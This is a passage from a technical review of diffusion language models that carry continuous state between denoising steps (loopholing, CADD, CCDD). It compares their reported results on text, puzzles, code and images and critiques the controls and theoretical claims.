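In a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 24, 59, 23 and 77 and a target of 29, for example, the solver can compute 24 + 59 = 83, 77 − 23 = 54 and 83 − 54 = 29. Game of 24 is the version with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. Jo and colleagues added loopholing to MGDM, a masked diffusion model designed for such puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

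| Puzzle | 6M parameters, standard | 6M, loopholing | 85M, standard | 85M, loopholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, four numbers | 45.0 | 56.3 | 86.5 | 94.4 |
| Countdown, five numbers | 5.9 | 10.3 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Game of 24 | 12 | 28 | 47 | 63 |

These scores count a solution only if it uses the numbers provided, which the original evaluation of MGDM did not check. With MGDM's original decoder, the larger models scored 62% and 82% on Game of 24 under the looser rule, and 52% and 64% under the strict one. Excluding invalid solutions therefore reduced the advantage from 20 points to 12.

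Jo and colleagues attribute the gains to preserved ambiguity, meaning the model can keep several solution paths open instead of committing early. But the sampler still commits tokens as before. The loopholing model also used more computation over the same number of training epochs, which would explain the gains equally well.

Deschenaux and colleagues removed this advantage by training loopholing models for 23% fewer updates, so that the total computation was equal. On hard Sudoku puzzles with 30 of the 81 digits given, the masked model with loopholing solved 87.5%, while MDLM solved 30.2% in earlier work. Among uniform diffusion models, the one with loopholing solved 91.0% and Duo, a newer uniform model, solved 58.4%. The given digits determine the whole solution, so carrying state between steps should help a lot, and the gains are much larger than on web text.

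### What the controls rule out

The simplest alternative explanation for loopholing's gains is the amount of training. Jo and colleagues trained a standard MDLM for two million updates, twice as many as the loopholing model. Its generative perplexity was 108.22, hardly better than the 108.94 after one million. This comparison favors the baseline, because the longer-trained MDLM used about 54% more arithmetic than the loopholing model, counting both forward passes and weight updates. The extra training did lower perplexity on held-out text from 23.05 to 22.54, nearly half of loopholing's 1.15-point gain on that measure.

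Extra parameters also make little difference. Adding a small two-layer network to the path of the hidden vector lowered perplexity on One Billion Word only slightly, from 25.95 to 25.87.

Another control kept the two-pass training but replaced the hidden vector with a token drawn from the prediction. After 200,000 updates, generative perplexity was 103.52 for MDLM, 93.71 with the sampled token and 55.04 with the hidden vector. Two-pass training by itself therefore accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The control is a weak stand-in for token feedback in general, though, because a random draw often misses the likeliest token and contains no information about confidence. Soft-masking gets most of its benefit from exactly these two items. (The MDLM in this test scored better than the one trained five times as long, so differences of a few points between separately trained models probably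 mean little.)

To test whether the benefit builds up over a run, Jo and colleagues replaced the carried vector every $k$ steps with a fresh one, which the network computed from the current text and a zero vector. Generative perplexity improved as $k$ grew. Extra effective depth can't fully explain this, because a reset model still runs a second time on the current text. The vectors evidently accumulate something useful over many steps, even though training covers only a single round of feedback.

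Training on longer chains made the results worse. Jo and colleagues trained the finished model for 10,000 more updates with three or four runs per update, sampling tokens between runs as in real generation. They backpropagated the loss through every run but the first. Generative perplexity rose from 49.13 to 83.08 with three runs and to 60.07 with four. They suggest that the model came to depend on particular patterns in the vectors, which it could now shape itself. It is unclear why three runs did more damage than four, and 10,000 updates may have been too few for the model to recover from the change.

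Loopholing does little for autoregressive models. Passing each word's hidden vector to the next lowered perplexity from 17.27 to 16.57, but generative perplexity only from 34.40 to 34.21. Jo and colleagues reason that an autoregressive model loses one prediction per step, while a diffusion model loses many. Another reason is that an autoregressive Transformer normally stores intermediate results from every layer for all earlier words and reuses them at each new one, so much of its computation already carries over from step to step.

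Finally, they measured how much each prediction differed from the one 20 steps earlier. With loopholing, the predictions changed more in the first half of a 1,024-step run and less in the second, and their entropy was lower throughout. Jo and colleagues interpret this as faster progress followed by less oscillation, but a model that settled on its predictions earlier would show the same pattern even if those predictions were wrong. The measurement doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so it is only indirect evidence that loopholing reduces the kind of oscillation Wang and colleagues observed.

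### Is it the distribution that helps?

Jo and colleagues' central hypothesis is that generation improves when detailed information from before sampling, such as the predicted distribution, reaches the next step. None of their controls passes on the full distribution, so the gain could come from the relative likelihoods of candidate words or from other content of the hidden vector, such as partial results about syntax or neighbouring words.

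The exact output distribution contains nearly all the information in the hidden vector. The output layer is a linear map from 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, so someone who knew all the resulting probabilities exactly could in general solve for the 768 numbers. But much of that information appears only as tiny differences between the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. A more useful question is whether the next step needs anything beyond the plausible candidates and their probabilities.

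Deschenaux and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained the uniform loopholing model with the expected embedding in place of the hidden vector. The expected embedding is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The models learned to solve word problems by writing short Python programs. On GSM8K, at 1,024 steps, accuracy was 38.7% with the expected embedding and 34.5% with the hidden vector. Duo, which passes on only tokens, solved 17.2%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the expected-embedding version also restored the exact embeddings of the question at every step, which standard loopholing does not. The result still suggests that on this task the expected embedding helps at least as much as the hidden vector.

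On OpenWebText, by contrast, the expected embedding raised generative perplexity. The hidden vector may hold information about topic or style that an average over candidate words blurs. Both experiments used uniform diffusion, and nobody appears to have run the same test on a masked model. Cardei and colleagues fed the whole distribution into a masked model and lowered its generative perplexity by 45%. This is close to loopholing's 55%, but the baselines and training procedures were different.

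Deschenaux and colleagues then removed the tokens from the intermediate steps. Their method, LAW, starts from random tokens, passes only the expected embedding from step to step, and chooses the words once, at the end. It solved 42.2% of the GSM8K problems and 96.5% of the hard Sudoku puzzles, more than loopholing on both. When they passed the hidden vector instead, GSM8K accuracy fell below 1.5%, compared with 35.8% for the expected embedding under the same settings. The hidden vector may fail because it comes from a different space than the token embeddings, which it has to replace in LAW but only supplements in loopholing.

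### Adapting trained models and scaling up

Loopholing can be added to a finished model without changing its output at first, because the normalisation factors can start at zero. Jo and colleagues did this with the MDLM they had trained for a million updates.

| Training | Perplexity | Generative perplexity, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM, before adaptation | 23.05 | 108.94 |
| 10,000 updates with loopholing | 22.39 | 78.31 |
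| 50,000 updates | 21.91 | 61.96 |
| 100,000 updates | 21.71 | 57.20 |
| 200,000 updates | 21.50 | 51.51 |
| Loopholing from scratch, 1 million updates | 21.90 | 49.13 |

Extra training alone can't explain this, since a million more updates with plain masks brought MDLM only to 22.54 and 108.22. After 100,000 updates, the adapted model has about 87% of the generative gain of a model trained from scratch. The comparable share for soft-masking was about 55%. Hidden vectors may be easier to add to an existing network because they leave the mask embedding intact, whereas a soft mask overwrites part of it.

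The largest model in the paper has 424 million parameters. After 100,000 updates, loopholing lowered its perplexity from 22.49 to 20.20 and its generative perplexity from 85.62 to 40.10. After the same amount of training, loopholing lowered the 169M model's perplexity by less, from 27.20 to 26.14.

Jo and colleagues conclude that the advantage does not shrink with size, but the 169M models in their generative comparison probably trained ten times as long as the 424M models. The scores listed for the 169M models, 108.94 and 49.13, match those of the million-update models to the second decimal, while the 169M models from the sampled-token test, trained for 200,000 updates, scored 103.52 and 55.04. The comparison within the 424M size is unaffected, and loopholing still roughly halves generative perplexity there.

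### Costs and the comparison with recurrent networks

Jo and colleagues report that loopholing increases training time by about 30%. This is consistent with the added computation, because loopholing adds a forward pass to 90% of the updates, and a standard update takes about as much computation as three forward passes. The method also needs more memory because it keeps a hidden vector as well as an embedding for every position.

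They also concede that loopholing has no rigorous grounding in diffusion theory. For example, the perplexity bound describes a model that reads a partial sequence, runs twice, and predicts the missing words from that sequence alone. During generation, the carried vectors depend on all the earlier steps, so the bound does not quite describe the model that generates the text. A perplexity of 21.90 is therefore a valid measure of prediction but gives no guarantee about the generated text.

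Jo and colleagues compare their method to a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a hidden vector from each step to the next. When such a network generates text, each word it produces also becomes part of the next input. Loopholing likewise passes both a hidden vector and the output of each denoising step to the next step. But a recurrent network is usually trained by running through its sequence in order, and the loss at a late step can change what the network learns to store at an early one. Loopholing trains at random points in the denoising process, without running through the steps in order.

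In a recurrent network, training can make an early step store information that is useful only later. Loopholing's stop-gradient reduces training compute but also prevents this. The network learns to predict words and to use the hidden vector from the previous step, but it isn't trained to make that vector useful to the next step. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* makes the same distinction between learning to use the hidden state and learning to generate it.

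### Later methods that pass hidden states

The method in that paper, Relay, lets the loss flow back through several denoising steps, so training also shapes what the model passes on. Deschenaux and colleagues report that Relay and a similar method, PUMBA, both perform better without a stop-gradient. In their own experiments with LAW, however, removing the stop-gradient lowered GSM8K accuracy from 42.2% to 20.2%. Longer chains also made results worse in the original loopholing paper.

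The training sequences may explain the disagreement. Relay and PUMBA reveal the correct tokens step by step during training, so each run passes its state to a run that sees more of the text. LAW's second run receives no newly revealed tokens. The extra loopholing runs did include sampling, but they were added only briefly, to a model that had already learned to work without them. No published experiment seems to compare the two kinds of training with everything else held equal.

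*MetaState* gives a frozen diffusion model a separate memory with a fixed number of continuous slots, regardless of text length, that persist across all denoising steps. The added components are trained by backpropagating the loss through a chain of $K$ steps. This memory can hold information about the text as a whole, but the added components have to learn how to write to it and read from it. Loopholing instead reuses the vectors that the network already computes for each position.

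Among methods tested on large models, the one most similar to loopholing comes from *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which adds it to LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. This method also passes on the final hidden vectors, but it feeds them into a new attention layer in the first block, so each position can use the previous vectors of all the others. The new layer adds 0.8% to the parameters and 3.8% to the generation time. Training runs through several consecutive denoising steps and computes a loss at each one, with a stop-gradient between steps.

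The training set has 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. One version trains only the new components, while the other also trains a small set of added weights that adapt the original network. The table shows accuracy for LLaDA-8B-Instruct at the full step budget.

| Benchmark | Output tokens | Original model | New components only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 128 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 38.3 |
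| Countdown | 256 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 128 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 83.5 |

Most of the gain requires adapting the original network, so the last column combines the benefit of the carried vectors with that of fine-tuning on worked solutions. The middle column is closer to a test of the vectors alone, and its gains are at most two points. At half the step budget, however, the new components alone added 6.6 points on Countdown at both lengths, but less than a point on GSM8K.

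Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the final hidden vectors change between steps on ten GSM8K problems. The cosine similarity between consecutive steps, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was between 0.96 and 0.99. They take this as a sign that the previous vector is a reliable starting point. It also suggests that the mismatch between training and generation is small when each step adds only a few tokens. But neighbouring layers within a single run had an average similarity of 0.93, so high values are normal in this network, and the small differences between vectors may contain most of the important information.

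Deschenaux and colleagues list DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model in Google's Gemma family, among the systems that pass a continuous state between denoising steps. According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), it refines text in blocks of 256 tokens and uses uniform noise, so it resembles the uniform version of loopholing more than the masked one.

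## Continuously augmented discrete diffusion: a noisy vector behind each mask

Soft masks and hidden vectors both come from the network's previous step, so training with them takes a second run of the network. *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CADD, which avoids that second run by giving every masked position a vector that follows its own diffusion process. A fixed formula describes this process, so a training example needs only random noise. The researchers, most of them at Apple, are a different group from the one that found the rounding fault in generative perplexity. They released the paper in October 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR 2026.

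### Gaussian diffusion

Many image generators use Gaussian diffusion, which adds noise to data and trains a network to remove it. Take a vector $\mathbf{z}_0$, draw a vector $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and mix the two:

$$\mathbf{z}_t=\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,\mathbf{z}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\gamma_t}\,\boldsymbol\epsilon$$

The schedule $\bar\gamma_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, where the vector is clean, to 0 at $t=1$, where only noise is left. The network learns to estimate $\mathbf{z}_0$ from $\mathbf{z}_t$. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the clean vector, then the sampler moves the noisy vector partway towards that estimate and adds a little fresh noise.

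Earlier text models applied this process to token embeddings and converted the vectors to tokens only at the end. Zheng and colleagues argue that such models blur the identity of words, because no position holds a definite token until the last step. CADD also keeps the masking process, so the tokens already unmasked give the vectors a fixed context.

### What happens to a token's vector

While a token is visible, its vector is its embedding. Once a mask replaces the token, the vector becomes noisy according to the formula above. The amount of noise depends only on the time $t$, so a token masked a moment ago has as much noise as one masked long before. The signal therefore drops abruptly when the token is masked, then declines smoothly.

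The main experiments use a simpler mixture with the same effect, $(1-t)\,\mathbf{z}_0+t\,\boldsymbol\epsilon$, and mask a share $t$ of the tokens. At $t=0.3$, about 30% of the positions hold a mask, and the vector behind each mask is 0.7 times the true token's embedding plus 0.3 times the noise. The network's input at a masked position is the mask embedding plus this vector.

As in MDLM, the network predicts a token distribution for each mask, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true token's probability, but without the $1/t$ weight. The full derivation has a second loss term, the squared error between the true and estimated clean vectors. Most of the experiments omit it because a network that predicts the right token also yields the right vector.

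During training, the vector contains a noisy copy of the answer. Zheng and colleagues illustrate its influence with the sentence "A model sits on the mat". They masked "model" and gave the network that word's embedding with different amounts of noise. The network predicted "model" at $t=0.1$ and $0.3$, "vase" at $0.5$, "tank" at $0.7$ and "and" at $1$. "And" is ungrammatical there, although the rest of the sentence was visible. In training, pure noise occurs only when every token is masked, so the network had never been trained on pure noise in a nearly complete sentence.

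During generation the correct token is unknown, so the vector comes from the network's own guesses. This creates a different mismatch from the one in two-pass training. The network learned to rely on a vector that always pointed to the correct token, so a wrong guess can reinforce itself. The noise schedule limits the damage early on, when guesses are least reliable, because the vector is then mostly noise.

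### One generation step

Generation starts with a mask and a vector of pure noise at every position. A step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ has four parts:

1. The network reads the tokens, masks and vectors, and predicts a distribution for every mask.
2. The sampler chooses which masks to fill, with the same probabilities as in MDLM, and draws their tokens from the predictions.
3. At each retained mask, it turns the prediction into an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_0$ of the clean vector.
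4. It draws the next noisy vector from a normal distribution centred between that estimate and the old vector.

With $\gamma=\bar\gamma_t/\bar\gamma_s$, the centre is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\gamma_s}\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\bar\gamma_t}\,\hat{\mathbf{z}}_0+\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1-\bar\gamma_s)}{1-\bar\gamma_t}\,\mathbf{z}_t$$

and the variance of each number is $(1-\bar\gamma_s)(1-\gamma)/(1-\bar\gamma_t)$. If $\bar\gamma$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step, the new vector is 0.26 times the estimate plus 0.73 times the old vector, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.37.

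A soft mask, by contrast, has no noise schedule, and the decoder rebuilds it at every step from the latest prediction alone, as in the rule of Hersche and colleagues. CADD's vector persists, so earlier estimates still contribute to it directly, but their weight shrinks as the noise does, and the first estimates contribute almost nothing by the end of a run. Multiplying the old vector's weights over successive steps shows that its share shrinks to 19% between $\bar\gamma=0.25$ and $\bar\gamma=0.75$, however many steps the sampler takes.

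When the sampler fills a mask, it replaces the noisy vector with the embedding of the chosen token, which carries no information beyond the token itself. If "coffee" was almost as likely as "tea", that information is lost once the sampler commits "tea", as in MDLM.

### The likeliest token or the weighted mean

The estimate in part 3 can be hard or soft. The hard estimate is the embedding of the most likely token. The soft estimate is the mean of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability.

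Suppose the vocabulary has only "coffee", with the embedding (1, 0), and "tea", with (0, 1). The old vector is (0.5, 0.3), which leans towards "coffee", and $\bar\gamma$ again rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The table shows both estimates for the two predictions that Jo and colleagues used to define the sampling wall. The last two columns give the centre of the next vector, before fresh noise is added.

| Coffee, tea | Hard estimate | Soft estimate | Next vector, hard | Next vector, soft |
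|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.37, 0.48) | (0.49, 0.35) |
| 0.20, 0.80 | (0, 1) | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.37, 0.48) | (0.42, 0.43) |

The hard estimate is the same whether the prediction is nearly even or four to one, so within a single step it discards the information in Jo and colleagues' example. Some of that information can be recovered over several steps, because the most likely token will probably change more often at an uncertain position, which leaves the vector between the candidates.

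The main experiments nevertheless use the hard estimate. On web text, it gave a MAUVE of 0.24 and an entropy of 5.31, compared with 0.18 and 5.42 for the soft estimate. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a choice between sharper and more varied output. The soft estimate's entropy is closer to the 5.44 of real web pages.

This trade-off may depend on training. When Zheng and colleagues added the squared-error term to the loss, the soft estimate also reached 0.24, whichever estimate the added term used. The hard estimate then scored 0.24 or 0.22. They report no entropies for these versions, so it is unclear whether the soft estimate still gave more variety.

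### Random noise and words drawn together

When generation starts with every token masked, a carried state needs random noise to help prevent clashes such as "Hong Aviv", and CADD's vectors contain that noise. The network reads all the vectors at once, so it can raise the probability of "Kong" if the neighbouring vector leans towards "Hong".

If this effect were strong, CADD should gain most when generation takes few steps and each step unmasks many tokens. In the experiments on web text, it gained least with few steps. That doesn't rule the effect out, because fewer steps also give the vectors fewer chances to converge on the same answer.

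### Results on web text

The text model uses MDLM's architecture with no added parameters, for a total of about 168 million, and was trained on OpenWebText. Zheng and colleagues generated 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens for each number of sampling steps.

| Steps | MAUVE, MDLM | MAUVE, CADD | Generative perplexity, MDLM | Generative perplexity, CADD | Entropy, MDLM | Entropy, CADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
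| 128 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 5.52 | 5.48 |
| 256 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 55.8 | 49.6 | 5.49 | 5.40 |
| 512 | 0.031 | 0.140 | 53.0 | 46.1 | 5.48 | 5.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.042 | 0.240 | 51.3 | 44.6 | 5.46 | 5.31 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.270 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 5.45 | 5.24 |

With 4,096 steps for 1,024 tokens, about 3,190 of the steps fill no mask. They are useless to MDLM, whose scores barely change. CADD's vectors keep moving during these steps, and its generative perplexity falls by another fifth. Zheng and colleagues describe the extra steps as "thinking more" in their conference slides. (The paper puts the accompanying rise in MAUVE at 0.3, but its plotted values differ by 0.03.)

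Entropy falls to 5.24, well below that of real pages, so reduced variety probably accounts for part of the drop in generative perplexity. One printed sample uses the word "balance" more than a dozen times in a single passage. But MAUVE also rises, so repetition doesn't explain the whole gain.

The ICLR version adds a stronger baseline, the uniform diffusion model Duo. At 128 steps, the better of two Duo versions scored 0.096 on MAUVE, against 0.017 for CADD. At 1,024 steps, the better version equalled CADD's 0.240, with a generative perplexity of 47.3 against CADD's 44.6. Duo has no carried state, so a model without one did about as well on MAUVE up to one step per token. CADD was clearly ahead only at 4,096 steps, where neither Duo version scored above 0.128.

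It is also unclear how much text CADD was trained on. Zheng and colleagues report about two million updates with 256 texts each, to match MDLM's 262 billion tokens. At 1,024 tokens per text, that is 524 billion tokens, twice the stated total. Even if CADD was trained for twice as long as MDLM, the extra training probably explains little of its gain, since Jo and colleagues doubled MDLM's training and its generative perplexity hardly changed.

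CADD can also be added to a trained model. After training on 50 billion more tokens with CADD, an existing MDLM matched the MAUVE of 0.240 at 1,024 steps and reached a generative perplexity of 40.3, slightly better than CADD trained from scratch. No control model received the same extra training with plain masks.

Perplexity on held-out text is nearly the same for both methods, at most 23.2 for MDLM and 23.1 for CADD. But CADD's figure covers only token prediction. It omits the continuous part of the bound, which would offset the help the network gets from a vector containing a noisy copy of the answer. Zheng and colleagues warn against comparing the bounds directly, and the small difference isn't evidence that CADD predicts better.

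### Averaging over several vectors

The sampler can also draw several noisy vectors for each mask, run the network once for each set, and average the predictions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this made the output less diverse, although they propose it as a way to explore alternative words and increase diversity. With four sets at 1,024 steps, entropy fell from 5.31 to 5.20, while MAUVE rose to 0.39 and generative perplexity dropped to 18.7.

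Averaging over four sets at 1,024 steps takes as many runs of the network as using one set at 4,096 steps. The 4,096-step setup gave a MAUVE of 0.27 and a generative perplexity of 35.3, so averaging was the better use of the extra computation. A single noisy vector may lead the network to a wrong prediction, and the average depends less on any one draw.

The results for two sets are doubtful because their generative perplexities exactly match those of the model adapted from MDLM at all five step counts. One curve is probably a copy of the other.

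### Images

CADD's gains are larger on images. Zheng and colleagues treated each 32-by-32-pixel image as a sequence of 3,072 tokens, one for each of the three colour values in every pixel, with a vocabulary of 256 tokens. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's representations of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

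| Method | CIFAR-10, 512 steps | ImageNet, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | 4.66 | 7.91 |
| Masked sub-tokens (Chao and colleagues) | 3.26 | 6.98 |
| CADD | 2.88 | 3.74 |

On ImageNet, CADD also beats the best purely continuous method in the comparison, which scored 5.02. A noisy vector may be more useful for colours than for words, because a nearly correct value gives nearly the right shade, while a word close in meaning can still make a sentence wrong.

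The baseline scores come from Chao and colleagues' paper, so differences in sampling could account for part of the gap. The choice of network also has a large effect on the score. When Zheng and colleagues used another common image architecture, CADD scored 4.70 on CIFAR-10, no better than plain masked diffusion with the original architecture.

### Code at seven billion parameters

The best-controlled comparison in the paper is in the code experiments. DiffuCoder is a masked diffusion model with seven billion parameters, adapted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder by training on 65 billion tokens. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptation using CADD, with the same amount of data and the same training settings. They also trained a second version that started from the finished DiffuCoder. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when generating up to 512 tokens in 512 steps. BigCodeBench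 has more practical tasks that use many software libraries.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61.6 | 51.8 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 46.1 | 16.2 |
| DiffuCoder | 67.1 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 40.2 | 12.8 |
| CADD, from Qwen2.5-Coder | 72.0 | 63.4 | 75.7 | 63.2 | 42.1 | 17.6 |
| CADD, from DiffuCoder | 73.8 | 64.6 | 73.9 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 15.5 |

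The first CADD version beats DiffuCoder on all six tests, by 1.5 to 4.9 points. The largest gains come from only a few problems, eight on HumanEval and seven on the hard part of BigCodeBench, and Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs. The improvement across all six tests is more persuasive, although the tests overlap. The gains also appear at a full step budget, where trained soft masks reduced Dream-7B's accuracy on code.

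The second version is less informative. It scores slightly below DiffuCoder on MBPP and MBPP+, and the paper doesn't compare it with a DiffuCoder trained further on plain masks. Qwen2.5-Coder is ahead of CADD on MBPP and the full BigCodeBench in the paper's table, although Zheng and colleagues write that CADD surpasses it on every benchmark.

### Cost and a missing test

CADD adds almost no overhead to training, because the network runs once per update. The 169M model processed 47,152 tokens per second with CADD and 47,416 without, and memory use rose from 1.36 to 1.49 gigabytes. By comparison, soft masks roughly doubled training time and loopholing added about 30%.

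Both methods took half an hour to generate 5,000 texts on eight H100 processors. But CADD, like loopholing, has to run the network even on idle steps. An MDLM that skips the network on those steps needs only about 906 network runs to generate one text in 4,096 steps.

No experiment removes the vector from a trained CADD model. The closest comparisons are with separately trained models, MDLM and DiffuCoder, which differ from CADD in both training and generation. There is also no experiment that keeps the noise but withholds the network's guesses. Such a test would show whether the carried information matters or whether some randomness in the input is enough.

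Part of this test could be run on the released seven-billion-parameter model. AlphaNeural's *CADD Base 7B*, a hosting company's page for the model, describes one setting that turns the vectors off and another that switches between the hard estimate (the default) and the soft one. But a network that has always received a vector might do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar, so a fair test would also need a model that sometimes trained without the vector.

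## Coevolutionary continuous discrete diffusion: denoising tokens and representations together

In CADD, the vector behind a mask is a noisy embedding of one token, and the sampler discards the vector when it commits the token. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues) introduces CCDD, whose vectors represent each token in the context of the whole text. Each position keeps its vector until generation ends, even after its token is committed. The vectors are modeled on those of an existing language model, so any improvement could come from that model's knowledge rather than from keeping the vectors. The researchers, from MIT, Microsoft Research and three other institutions, released the paper in October 2025 and published a revised version at ICML 2026.

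### Noising the text twice

A frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed, first turns each training text into one vector per token. CCDD then damages the tokens and the vectors separately. At time $t$, each token survives with probability $\eta_t$ and otherwise becomes a mask, while each vector becomes

$$\mathbf{z}_t=\alpha_t\,\mathbf{z}_0+\sigma_t\,\boldsymbol\epsilon$$

This is the Gaussian noise that CADD uses, in different notation. The masks and the noise are drawn independently, so a visible token's vector is as noisy as a masked token's, whereas in CADD a visible token's vector is clean.

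One network receives the damaged tokens, the noisy vectors and the diffusion time. For each position, it predicts a distribution over tokens and estimates the clean vector, and each output depends on both the tokens and the vectors. Training minimises a weighted sum of the usual token loss and a squared error for the vectors. As in CADD, each update runs the network once.

The tokens follow the common schedule $\eta_t=1-t$. For the vectors, Zhou and colleagues recommend a schedule that loses information more slowly. As a result, the vectors become clear before the tokens during generation and can serve as a rough plan for them.

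The paper's evidence for this is weak. It compares a variance-preserving schedule, in which $\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$, with a linear one, and says the first keeps the vectors ahead. The published losses convert to perplexities on the One Billion Word dataset of 10.4 with the variance-preserving schedule and 13.3 with the linear one. But in this test the vectors encoded the full text, including the masked words. Clearer vectors make those words easier to predict, which lowers the loss whether or not the schedule helps generation.

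### Vectors that depend on context

A plain token embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so "bank" has one vector in both "river bank" and "savings bank". A contextual vector comes from a later layer of a language model, after the model has combined information from other positions, so it differs between the two phrases.

Zhou and colleagues use two encoders. RoBERTa-base, from 2019, was trained to fill in masked words. The newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B has about 600 million parameters and produces vectors for search and text comparison. Neither encoder runs during generation, because CCDD's own network has learned to produce similar vectors from noise.

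To choose between plain and contextual vectors, the CCDD paper compares purely continuous diffusion models trained on the outputs of different layers of Qwen3-Embedding. Layer 0, whose vectors contain no context, gave the smallest token loss but the largest error in the generated vectors. At layer 28, both were moderate. The paper's explanation is that plain embeddings are isolated points, which are hard targets for a smooth denoising process, while contextual vectors vary more gradually but are harder to convert back to words. CCDD avoids most of the conversion problem because it also generates the tokens directly.

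### One generation step

Generation starts from masks and pure noise, as in CADD. A step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ has three parts:

1. The network reads the tokens, masks and noisy vectors, and produces token distributions and estimates $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_0$ of the clean vectors.
2. The sampler chooses which masks to fill, as in MDLM, and draws their tokens from the distributions.
3. It moves every vector partway towards its estimate, with or without fresh noise.

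Without fresh noise, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{z}_s=\alpha_s\,\hat{\mathbf{z}}_0+\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\left(\mathbf{z}_t-\alpha_t\,\hat{\mathbf{z}}_0\right)$$

If $\alpha$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while $\sigma$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the new vector is 0.35 times the estimate plus 0.75 times the old vector. After the last step, the sampler outputs the tokens and discards the vectors.

Parts 2 and 3 use the network's output from part 1, so neither depends on the other's result. The sampler may draw "tea" while the vector at the same position moves towards "coffee". The network receives both on its next run and can correct the vector. Zhou and colleagues prove that separate updates lose nothing in the limit of very small steps, but the token and vector may disagree after a single large step.

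Clashes such as "Hong Aviv" also remain possible, as in CADD, because the sampler still draws each token separately.

The paper tests three networks. MDiT is a standard diffusion transformer with an extra input layer and output head for the vectors, and has 92.1 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. MMDiT follows an image-generation design that gives each kind of input its own weights and lets the two exchange information through attention. It has 216.2 million parameters in the main tests. MoEDiT has 104.0 million parameters and borrows from mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different sub-networks.

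### What the theorem compares

The paper's title calls CCDD a "latent reasoner", and its theory is meant to explain why a continuous state should help a model reason. The main theorem concerns the distributions that a model can have over its intermediate states. Let $\mathsf{F}_{\text{cont}}$ be the set of such distributions for continuous diffusion models. Let $\widetilde{\mathsf{F}}_{\text{disc}}$ be the corresponding set for discrete models, with each token sequence represented by its embedding vectors. The theorem states that

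$$\widetilde{\mathsf{F}}_{\text{disc}}\subsetneq\mathsf{F}_{\text{cont}}$$

In other words, continuous models can produce every distribution that discrete models can, and others as well.

A two-token vocabulary illustrates the proof. Each token's embedding is a single number, with "coffee" at 0 and "tea" at 1. A discrete model's state is always exactly 0 or 1, so its distribution consists of two points, with probabilities such as 0.49 and 0.51. Gaussian noise spreads a continuous model's state over the whole line, so its distribution is a smooth curve. A discrete model cannot produce that curve, which is the proof's basis for concluding that continuous models have a larger set of possible distributions.

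This argument shows that the sets differ, but not that one contains the other. Under the paper's assumptions, every continuous distribution at $t>0$ is smooth, so the two sets share no members and the stated inclusion fails. A continuous distribution can come very close to a discrete one with narrow peaks at 0 and 1. A theorem about approximation might therefore hold, but it would need an argument about what the networks can compute. The paper assumes equal architectures and parameter counts, but its proof doesn't use these assumptions.

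*Latent Shadows* (2026) claims a more direct link between discrete and continuous diffusion, in which the masking process is a deterministic projection of a hidden Gaussian process. Discrete paths would then be continuous paths with some information removed.

The definition of a state also limits the theorem, which compares intermediate states even though the finished text is a sequence of tokens in both cases. A masked model that predicts perfectly and fills one mask at a time can already produce any distribution over texts. Zhou and colleagues concede that the actual gap may be small and that large discrete models can approximate distributions well.

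The discrete model's state includes only the current tokens and masks. A masked model with loopholing also has a continuous state, so the theorem's argument supports carrying real-valued vectors in general, not Gaussian diffusion in particular.

The theorem also assumes numbers of unlimited precision, and the paper doesn't consider rounding. At 16-bit precision, a vector of 32 numbers, the size in the layer experiment, takes up 512 bits, so it has finitely many possible values, just as a token does. It can still hold far more information than a token from Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000, which conveys at most about 17 bits. Noise narrows this gap. When signal and noise are equally strong, each number conveys at most half a bit about its clean value, so the whole vector conveys at most 16 bits.

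### Comparison with looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, and produces tokens only at the end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that looping lets a transformer solve problems such as determining whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that runs a fixed number of layers can't do this for inputs of every size.

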